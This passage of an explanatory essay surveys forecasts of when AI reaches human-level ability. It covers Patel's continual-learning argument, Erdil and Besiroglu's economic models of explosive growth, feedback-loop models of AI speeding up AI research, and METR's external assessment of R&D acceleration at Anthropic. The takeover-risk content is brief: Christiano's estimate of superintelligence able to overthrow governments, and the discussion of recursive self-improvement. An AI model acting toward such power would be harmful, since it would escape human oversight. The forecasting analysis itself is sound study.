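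Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both. He argued that most of a tax return consists of short, familiar steps that a person or another AI can check one at a time. He also estimated that o1 took only about four months once its developers knew the idea worked. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Kokotajlo roughly accepted Patel's date for taxes but gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become superhuman at coding that year and to speed up research so much that inventions that had seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months.

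The June essay does not fit the slow-then-fast view perfectly, because Patel also predicted that the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer keep increasing computing power so quickly. That prediction belongs with the view that AI will come either soon or much later.

### How a model might learn from its work

By June 2026, computer use was still improving more slowly than coding, although it is easy to check whether an online order went through. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argued that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable for AI to improve at it quickly. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem at once on identical copies of the code. They cannot all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would block them. Companies can build imitation websites, and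 Patel expected AI to get good at building them too. But nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times, so an AI would have to learn from very few attempts, as people do.

One possible answer is to give models a context long enough to hold months of work, but Patel doubted that this could scale. Llama 3 70B, an open model made by Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token (roughly a word) in its context. Its weights store only about 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on, some 35 million times less. People likewise keep the few lessons that matter from their first six months in a job, rather than remembering everything word for word.

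To keep those lessons, a model would have to change its weights, and current methods need many examples to do that. The coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model from use, but that model has far more data to learn from than one person's job supplies. It gets more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them, which is what edits programmers accept.

Patel described two ways round this. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model keeps the full context of a long session, and a second copy without that context is trained to make the same predictions, so that what the first copy learned ends up in the second's weights. Nobody has to score the result, but the method can pass on only what the model learned during the session. In the second, more speculative approach, which Patel calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of its job and practises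 there. A system called EfficientZero does something similar with Atari games. After two hours on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for the same time, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. A workplace would be much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

Patel thought methods like these might, by the end of 2027, let an AI work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and add what it had learned to its weights. A year earlier, Greenblatt had suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning might be enough. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something goes well or badly and adjusting. AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

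### Why the later change would be fast

Copies of an AI could pool what they learn on the job, whereas most of what a human employee learns stays with that employee. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel imagined copies of one model working throughout the economy and combining what each learned from its own job. Ten thousand copies working for a month would gather more than 800 years of experience. He thought that such an AI might soon become a superintelligence even without further improvements to the underlying algorithm. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", to distinguish it from one in which AI rewrites its own software.

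Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best human learners, with no more computing per lesson, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. If learning that well takes much more computing, it would improve more slowly.

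Patel had another reason to expect a jump. In a passage in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the December essay, Patel argues that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so AI that matches the median worker is worth less than one would expect. AI that matches the best would be worth far more, and because every copy is about equally good, a company could run as many as it could afford.

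He expected this to happen gradually, and compared continual learning with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and companies were still improving it five years later. He expected them to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. He also expected competitors to copy each advance before any company got far ahead.

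He also expected diminishing returns from pooling what AI copies learn. A thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot that was new, but the millionth would rarely see anything that the others had missed. If errors fell in proportion to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of copies, going from a thousand copies to a million would halve the errors, and halving them again would take a billion copies. This makes the fast part of the forecast less abrupt than the "huge discontinuity" Patel spoke of in June. Growth could still be very fast by ordinary standards, since the copies would be doing useful work throughout.

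### Karpathy, Sutskever and Byrnes

Other researchers also thought AI lacked something basic, but not all of them expected a sudden change once AI had it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Karpathy preferred "the decade of agents". He thought of an agent as an employee or intern, and most agents could not yet do the work of one.

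*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz's commentary, gives more of Karpathy's reasoning. Karpathy had recently written nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, and found models little help because they kept trying to replace his unusual code with the standard version. He also knew of no equivalent in language models to sleep, which seems to turn people's experience of the day into lasting knowledge. His ten-year figure came from intuition, after fifteen years of watching predictions about AI. He expected progress to continue at about its past rate and thought every part of the system needed improvement. Mowshowitz objected that investment was much larger than in 2015 and that AI was already speeding up AI research, so there was little reason to expect the next ten years to resemble the last ten.

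Karpathy also expected AGI to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. He therefore forecast slow progress at first and gradual progress afterwards, without the explosion that Patel predicted.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he agreed with Patel about continual learning, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sounded more hopeful that August. By October 2026, Lambert thought that Sutskever had been early in some ways, because coding agents had made experiments so much easier that good ideas were only then becoming more valuable than good engineering.

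Steven Byrnes thinks AGI will come from a different method, closer to how the brain learns, and that change will be very abrupt once someone finds it. If he is right, progress in today's models is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated a related claim, that developers cannot train a system that began by imitating text to learn continually, and would have to build in that ability from the start. One reader answered that the obstacle was probably cost and convenience, and that companies would try harder if their present approach began to fail.

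Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is trying to build such a system at Oak Lab, a company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows. If they are right, there is a limit to what an agent can learn from practice in simulations, including Patel's dreaming.

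Nathan Lambert took nearly the opposite position when he replied to Patel on his own site, Interconnects. He thought developers could get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free" by scaling their systems further, without solving the problem as Patel had described it. Patel's video editing counts against this so far, although models have become much better at using long contexts.

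### Patel changes his mind

On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, but that earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away.

| Written | Milestone | Patel's date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
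| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after the first versions |
| June 2026 | AI learns from each week's work with a user | Perhaps by the end of 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | A couple of years at most, possibly months |
| November 2026 | AI matches or beats the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

The dates have moved by only a few years, although the last milestone is much more demanding than learning a job. Patel has changed his mind more about how AI will advance. He now expects AI to do the research that removes its own limitations, as Kokotajlo argued in June 2025.

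He mentions evidence that AI is already speeding up work at the leading companies, including a study by METR inside Anthropic. But AI's progress in mathematics seems to have persuaded him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

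Ord had cautioned that AI was automating proof, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He also thinks AI research needs them less. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Working through thousands of unglamorous ideas would therefore be a very good way to improve a model, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

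He uses the transformer as an example. This is the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could speed up training and carry information across long passages. On this account, the invention needed someone to connect existing ideas and keep trying, which AI now does extremely well in mathematics.

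### Objections and what Patel kept

Cindy Wu, whose objections Patel answered on 24 November, doubted that AI research was so easy to score. She thought most of the work of making AGI was turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat, and then finding data to train on. Patel replied that pretraining already has such a measure in how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and that researchers could also test how quickly a model masters a new video game. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over from one task to others. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation but also worked for images.

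On data, Patel cited a study he had paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too. But this finding is about pretraining, and in December Patel had been concerned with later training, for which companies were paying doctors and other experts to write examples.

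Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI may automate AI research, but think it will then have to wait for data from other fields, so faster research inside an AI company is not evidence against their view. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it. Patel made a similar point about the macrophages: an automated researcher could invent a better way to learn, but its successors would still have to go into the laboratory and learn how the slides look. How long that takes depends on how efficiently they learn.

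In 2025, Mowshowitz had wanted to bet against Patel's dates because he thought they were too late. Five days after Patel's reversal, Mowshowitz wrote that many of the new forecasts were corrections people should have made months earlier. But he also worried that people were now overcorrecting, and warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

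Patel has kept more of the 2025 argument than his new date suggests. A reader who used AI every day at work, and saw nothing like what Patel described, asked whether he had a real job in which he did the same. Patel replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning makes models less productive, and that he still thinks so. He considers current models worse than people at almost everything, and thinks anyone who expects GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". But he no longer claims that AI must learn like a person before it can do the research that would make such learning possible. He expects a system good at AI research, perhaps GPT-7 or GPT-8, to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

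## Slow because computing power, data and the economy must grow together

Patel's 2025 forecast depended mainly on one missing ability. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also expected a slow start and very fast change later, but they thought AI lacked several abilities, and that gaining them would take more computing power, more data and a larger economy. The two had worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In April 2025 they told Patel, one of their investors, when they expected AI to do everything a person can do remotely. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years sooner. After that they expected the economy to double every year or two.

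### Which trend to extend

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) explains his date by questioning which trend supports a forecast of AGI within a few years. People who make that forecast usually point to how fast AI has improved and how little seems to be left. But no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and workers' share of national income has changed so little that extending that trend would put automation a century or more away. AI has become more impressive, but nobody knows how impressive it must be to do a whole job.

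He preferred to look at revenue, and chose Nvidia's because the company reports every quarter and sells chips to the whole AI industry. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He scaled that up to the world, allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, and got $20 trillion. Buyers spent roughly $100 billion on Nvidia's processors in 2024. That revenue would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion, so if it doubled every year, AI would fully automate remote work in seven or eight years.

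Erdil gave automation only a 30% chance of happening within ten years, because industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's annualised revenue was already growing by a steady $20 billion each quarter rather than by a steady percentage. If that continued, automation would be centuries away, which he thought much too pessimistic. He settled on a path between steady percentage growth and a straight line, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes about seventeen months and the one after that about two years.

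The weak point in this calculation is the $20 trillion. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of what people now charge, its suppliers would collect far less than remote workers now earn, so full automation could arrive while revenue was still well below Erdil's threshold.

He also used computing power to estimate the date, assuming that AI would at first need at least as much as the brains it replaced. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵, the chips matched about four million brains. If chip prices keep falling for twenty years and the world then spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, total capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations a second, or about ten times the computing power of all the human brains on Earth.

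### What people find easy

Erdil thinks many people are generalizing from the wrong tasks when they expect AI to do any task far more cheaply than a person as soon as it can do it at all. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks easy for people can be the hardest for machines, and vice versa. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. Erdil put AI's advantage at about a thousandfold for translation, and less than tenfold for researching a question online.

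Besiroglu's explanation is that evolution has done little to make people good at advanced language or chess, so machines can beat us at them more easily. People have had advanced language for perhaps 100,000 years and chess for far less, while animals have been moving about and pursuing goals for much longer.

On an Epoch AI podcast with Barnett in early 2025, Erdil suggested judging how far evolution has refined a skill by how much people differ at it. Chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing and software efficiency to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion, while people's food needs differ far less than that. This wide range in chess ability suggests that even the best players are far from any natural limit. By contrast, almost everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, so a machine probably has to be very efficient to match us. Erdil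 admits that the rule has exceptions, but it is still useful because without it, anyone could wait until AI mastered a skill and then say the skill had always been easy.

Erdil was mostly worried about agency, by which he meant making a plan, carrying it out and changing it when circumstances change. When Anthropic's Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*, it spent 48 hours stuck in a cave, even though it could have told a player how to get out. Patel suggested that Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

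### Why research cannot race ahead by itself

AI might not need all these abilities to speed up progress, because an AI that could do AI research might soon develop the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted this, partly because they thought a researcher's job was much messier than the coding and reasoning that models excel at. They also thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit research.

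Besiroglu pointed out that progress in AI software sped up in the deep learning era, when the computing power used for training also began to grow faster, and that most important advances come from companies with large numbers of chips. Some of those advances were ways of using hardware better. Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. Kokotajlo had also asked AI researchers how they would manage with a thirtieth of their computing power, and they thought they would still progress about a third as fast.

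Erdil answered that a badly run company can waste its chips, so research effort and computing power can each limit what the other achieves. A researcher with few chips also benefits from the discoveries of people who have many, so the survey could not show what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of the computing power, which nobody has tested. Besiroglu called the data "really quite poor" and thought it unclear whether research effort alone could make progress accelerate, even if experiments were not a constraint. In April 2025 Erdil put the chance of a software intelligence explosion over the following decade at about 10%. He defined this as software progress speeding up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled.

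New abilities also need data, and Erdil thought the most efficient way to get it would often be to put AI to work and see what happened. Inventions depend on the surrounding economy too. Edison tried many filaments before finding a good one for his light bulb, and then had to build power stations and run lines to homes because American homes had no electricity. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

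He also roughly estimated how many more major abilities AI might gain from growth in computing. Over about ten years, the computing used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten factors of ten, and AI had gained about one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, for every three of those factors. He thought perhaps three or four factors of ten remained before data centres took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would yield one more major ability. Besiroglu could think of at least three that AI might still need: keeping a very long task on track, acting independently, and fully understanding images and sound.

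### When labour can be built

The fast half of the forecast comes from economics. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. One of their arguments begins with a standard model of production:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

*Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is how productively the economy uses them. A country can use its savings to build more capital, but not to add workers. If its capital grows tenfold and its workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two, because each new machine adds less than the last when there are too few people to use it. If labour also grows tenfold, these diminishing returns disappear and output rises tenfold.

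AI that can replace workers turns labour into something an economy can build. Savings pay for machines and AI workers, which produce more output, which pays for more of both. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the model to the US economy and found that growth would settle at about

*g* = 1,262 × *s* / *c*^0.7

where *s* is the share of output that people save and *c* is the cost in dollars of building an AI that does one person's work. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI that used as much computing as a brain would have cost about $15,000.

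| Cost of one AI worker | Share of output saved | Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 20% | 6% | 11.5 years |
| $15,000 | 20% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| $15,000 | 40% | 60% | 1.2 years |
| $5,000 | 20% | 65% | 1.1 years |

These rates compound continuously and ignore depreciation. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, people would have to save about 40% of output, instead of 20%, to keep growth at 30%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much.

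The first row shows how much growth depends on the cost of an AI worker. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, and Erdil himself expects the first AI workers to need a lot of computing. If each cost $150,000, the economy would grow quickly but not explosively. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the same AI would cost a sixteenth as much after a decade. So the longer AI takes to become capable of replacing workers, the faster the economy could grow once it does. There was also far too little hardware in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

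Besiroglu gave Patel a simpler version. A leading AI chip cost about $30,000 and performed roughly as many operations as a brain. If it ran software as capable as a person, it could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in months. He concluded that the economy might double in about a year. This assumes that wages don't fall as AI workers multiply, but in the 2023 model they do, because each worker has much less capital to work with.

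So far *A* has stayed fixed. If AI workers also do research, *A* rises, and growth can keep getting faster instead of settling at a constant rate. Let *d* measure returns to scale, so that *d* = 1 means that doubling everything the economy can build doubles output, and let *r* measure how much research effort raises productivity. Growth accelerates if *r* + *d* > 1. Estimates for the United States put *r* at about 0.32, so growth would accelerate if *d* were above 0.68. On this account, growth accelerated in a similar way for most of history because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That link broke around 1900, when growing wealth stopped producing more people, but AI workers would restore it.

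### Laws, land and the last tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and found regulation the strongest. Countries have largely refrained from human cloning, which shows that they can give up a technology. Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that the world is less likely to give up AI, because it is worth more than cloning and probably matters more to national security. In 2023, they had also pointed out that England tried and failed to stop machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. That example is weaker than it looks, because England was still using the machines itself and only wanted to keep them from foreigners. A government afraid of AI would restrict its use at home, which is easier to police.

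Land and energy will eventually run out, but Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold first, even if the economy never used either more efficiently. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would take nearly eighteen years to raise output a hundredfold. The speed at which people can build factories and power stations seems a more serious limit. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would need twice the fastest rate on record there.

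Some tasks may resist automation, because machines can't do them or because people want a person to do them. Computers play better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. Suppose every task is essential, more of one can't make up for less of another, and automated tasks cost almost nothing. People then move to the tasks that remain, and output is proportional to 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of tasks still done by people. If AI takes over 1% of today's tasks each year, output grows by 1% in the first year, 2% when people still do half the tasks, 11% when their share falls from 10% to 9%, and 50% when it falls from 3% to 2%. Steady automation can therefore produce slow growth followed by very fast growth.

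If automation stops, so does the extra growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case where people keep a quarter of all tasks and other goods are a poor substitute for what people make, and output still rises eightfold. That is 30% a year if it takes eight years, but only about 5% a year if it takes forty. They thought the change was unlikely to take longer than thirty or forty years. Besiroglu complained to Patel that economists raise bottlenecks without saying how much they would slow growth. That is fair, but his own figures come from studies of how easily machines replace labour in today's economy, and nobody has measured this in an economy full of AI workers.

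Erdil and Besiroglu gave five of the nine objections a 10–33% chance each of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1–10% chance each. If the objections were independent, with a 20% chance for each of the first five and 5% for each of the other four, there would be only a 27% chance that none of them prevented it. But they think the objections are linked, because AI clever enough to get round one obstacle could probably get round others. They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (which they define as a 33–66% chance) if AGI arrives. LEAP's experts were much more cautious, expecting 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 even after rapid AI progress. On another Epoch AI podcast, a speaker who had projected 10% yearly growth by 2035 expected economists to call the figure insanely high and people in AI to call it insanely low.

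### The same model, decades apart

People who agree about how AI will transform the economy can still disagree about when. Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, shared most of this model. Both expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work throughout the economy rather than from what Dario Amodei has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They asked each other when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett's median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would be enough to produce it.

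Barnett and Erdil mostly agreed about what AI could do at the time. When Barnett tried to have an AI agent do routine computer tasks, it kept returning to the same web pages. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* (OscarD, 2025), an AI-generated summary that OscarD had not checked against the recording, attributes their disagreement to how many problems they thought were left. Barnett thought that AI had quickly solved games, language and mathematics, and that perhaps one or two major areas remained. Erdil expected more, including some that people would notice only after AI had solved the current ones.

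Barnett also noticed that Erdil's forecasts kept moving in one direction, and asked why he didn't "update all the way". Someone who can predict that they will shorten their timeline next year should shorten it now. Erdil said he had not revised his timeline often enough to show a bias, but he has revised it twice more since.

| When Erdil gave the forecast | His median |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI that can do any remote job in 40 years, about 2063 |
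| Early 2025 | The same in 30 years, about 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work in 20 years, about 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation in 2040 |

The two forecasts from 2025 are only months apart, so these medians are rough. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence of bias. His specific mistakes matter more. In 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach yearly revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By early 2025 he thought OpenAI might well reach $100 billion by 2029. He had also been too pessimistic about mathematics, but that bothered him less because he considered revenue a better guide to AI's effect on the economy.

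### Erdil in November 2026

Erdil's 2040 median comes from his discussion with Kokotajlo, which Patel published in November 2026. If that median covers physical work as well as remote work, Erdil has changed his forecast by more than the five years implied by the table.

His estimate of the chance of a software intelligence explosion has changed more. In April 2025 it averaged about 1% a year. He now gives 10–20% over three years, or 3.5–7% a year, even though he is describing a more extreme event, perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He still thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a high probability.

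This makes his forecast less clearly slow-then-fast. Suppose full automation comes within three years only if there is such an explosion. If the chance of an explosion in that time is 20%, his hazard rate falls from about 7% a year for those three years to 4% a year until 2040. If the chance is 10%, the rate rises from 3.5% to about 5%.

Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects AI's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to "melt away" as research accelerates. Erdil thinks the supply of real data and computing power would limit that research.

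Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game in the online computer game shop Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. In April 2025, Besiroglu said that if an AI finished a Steam game too new to be in its training data, that would be a substantial reason to think he was wrong and AGI was closer. Erdil now expects something like that within about a year, but still predicts full automation in 2040.

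## Fast within a few years because AI speeds up AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano think the shortages Erdil describes may not hold AI back for long. In their view, AI is already speeding up AI research, so the abilities it still lacks could arrive much sooner than past progress suggests. If they are right, the fast phase will begin within a year or two, or has already begun.

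Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, unless someone slows down. LEAP's experts give an average chance of about 1.7% a year, up to 2039, that AGI will arrive if it hasn't already. Christiano's figure is about twenty times as high, for a much more powerful system.

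### The feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, describes the process as a loop with three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Any of these links could be weak. AI might score higher on tests without becoming much more useful to researchers. Extra labour might achieve little if there are too few chips to run experiments. Extra effort might produce less and less as researchers use up the easy ideas. An intelligence explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of hardware.

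A simple model shows what "strong enough" means. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much a company gets out of a given amount of hardware. Suppose that hardware is fixed and that research labour is proportional to *A*, because better software lets the same chips do more research work. Labour then raises the growth rate of *A* in proportion to *A*^λ, where λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by about 41%. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find as software improves, which lowers the growth rate in proportion to *A*^β. Putting the two together gives

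growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the time that the next doubling takes by 2^(β−λ). If λ is larger than β, doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If β is larger, they get longer and the acceleration fades.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the one before if β is 0.4, and about 7% more if β is 0.6.

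| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months |
| Twenty-first doubling | 6 weeks | 24 months |
| Total for the first ten | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| Total for the first twenty | 5.6 years | 21 years |

A small difference in β leads to very different futures, but the effect takes years to show. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold, and would take five years at a steady six months each. With β at 0.4 they still take 3.7 years, which is fast but hardly an explosion. Fitting them into two years would require a β of about 0.1 or a much quicker first doubling. So people who expect superintelligence within a year or so of automated research are not just assuming that λ exceeds β, but also that progress will be much faster than this condition alone implies.

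Davidson gives no values for λ or β. Cotra's arithmetic, described below, amounts to assuming that λ is about 0.5, but it gives no value for β. In principle, we could estimate β from historical data. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty, so the ratio of β to λ equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of *A*. But companies have usually added researchers and chips together, so it is hard to tell what labour would achieve on its own, and good measures of either effort or software progress are scarce. Besiroglu was referring to this problem when he complained about the data.

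### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

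METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement it could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

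The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's progress accelerated less than it appears.

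Anthropic had already found it hard to measure a change of speed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored about eight points higher on the company's index than a model it had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken roughly six months. But Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where it placed the break between the old trend and the new one.

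Outsiders also cannot see many of the models that matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for that view. If he is right, the strongest evidence of a lasting acceleration comes from systems that few people outside the company have used.

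### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

AI progress can speed up without AI being the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

A better training method could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures of progress it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, partway through METR's baseline period, so part of the speed-up since then might reflect slow progress early in that period. METR lists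 an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons it could be wrong. A new training method also need not make further progress faster, as automated research would.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has sped progress up by 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues reached the same figure, which they had thought very unlikely three months earlier. But if the true overall speed-up is 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the result that shocked many forecasters would be at the upper end of his range.

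Readers cannot settle the question from the published report, because Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not public. METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

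There were other limits. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capability work. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

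Anthropic's public account of how much AI speeds up its research was more cautious than its private one, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to look impressive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's judgement that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

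In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

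As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may do so soon.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

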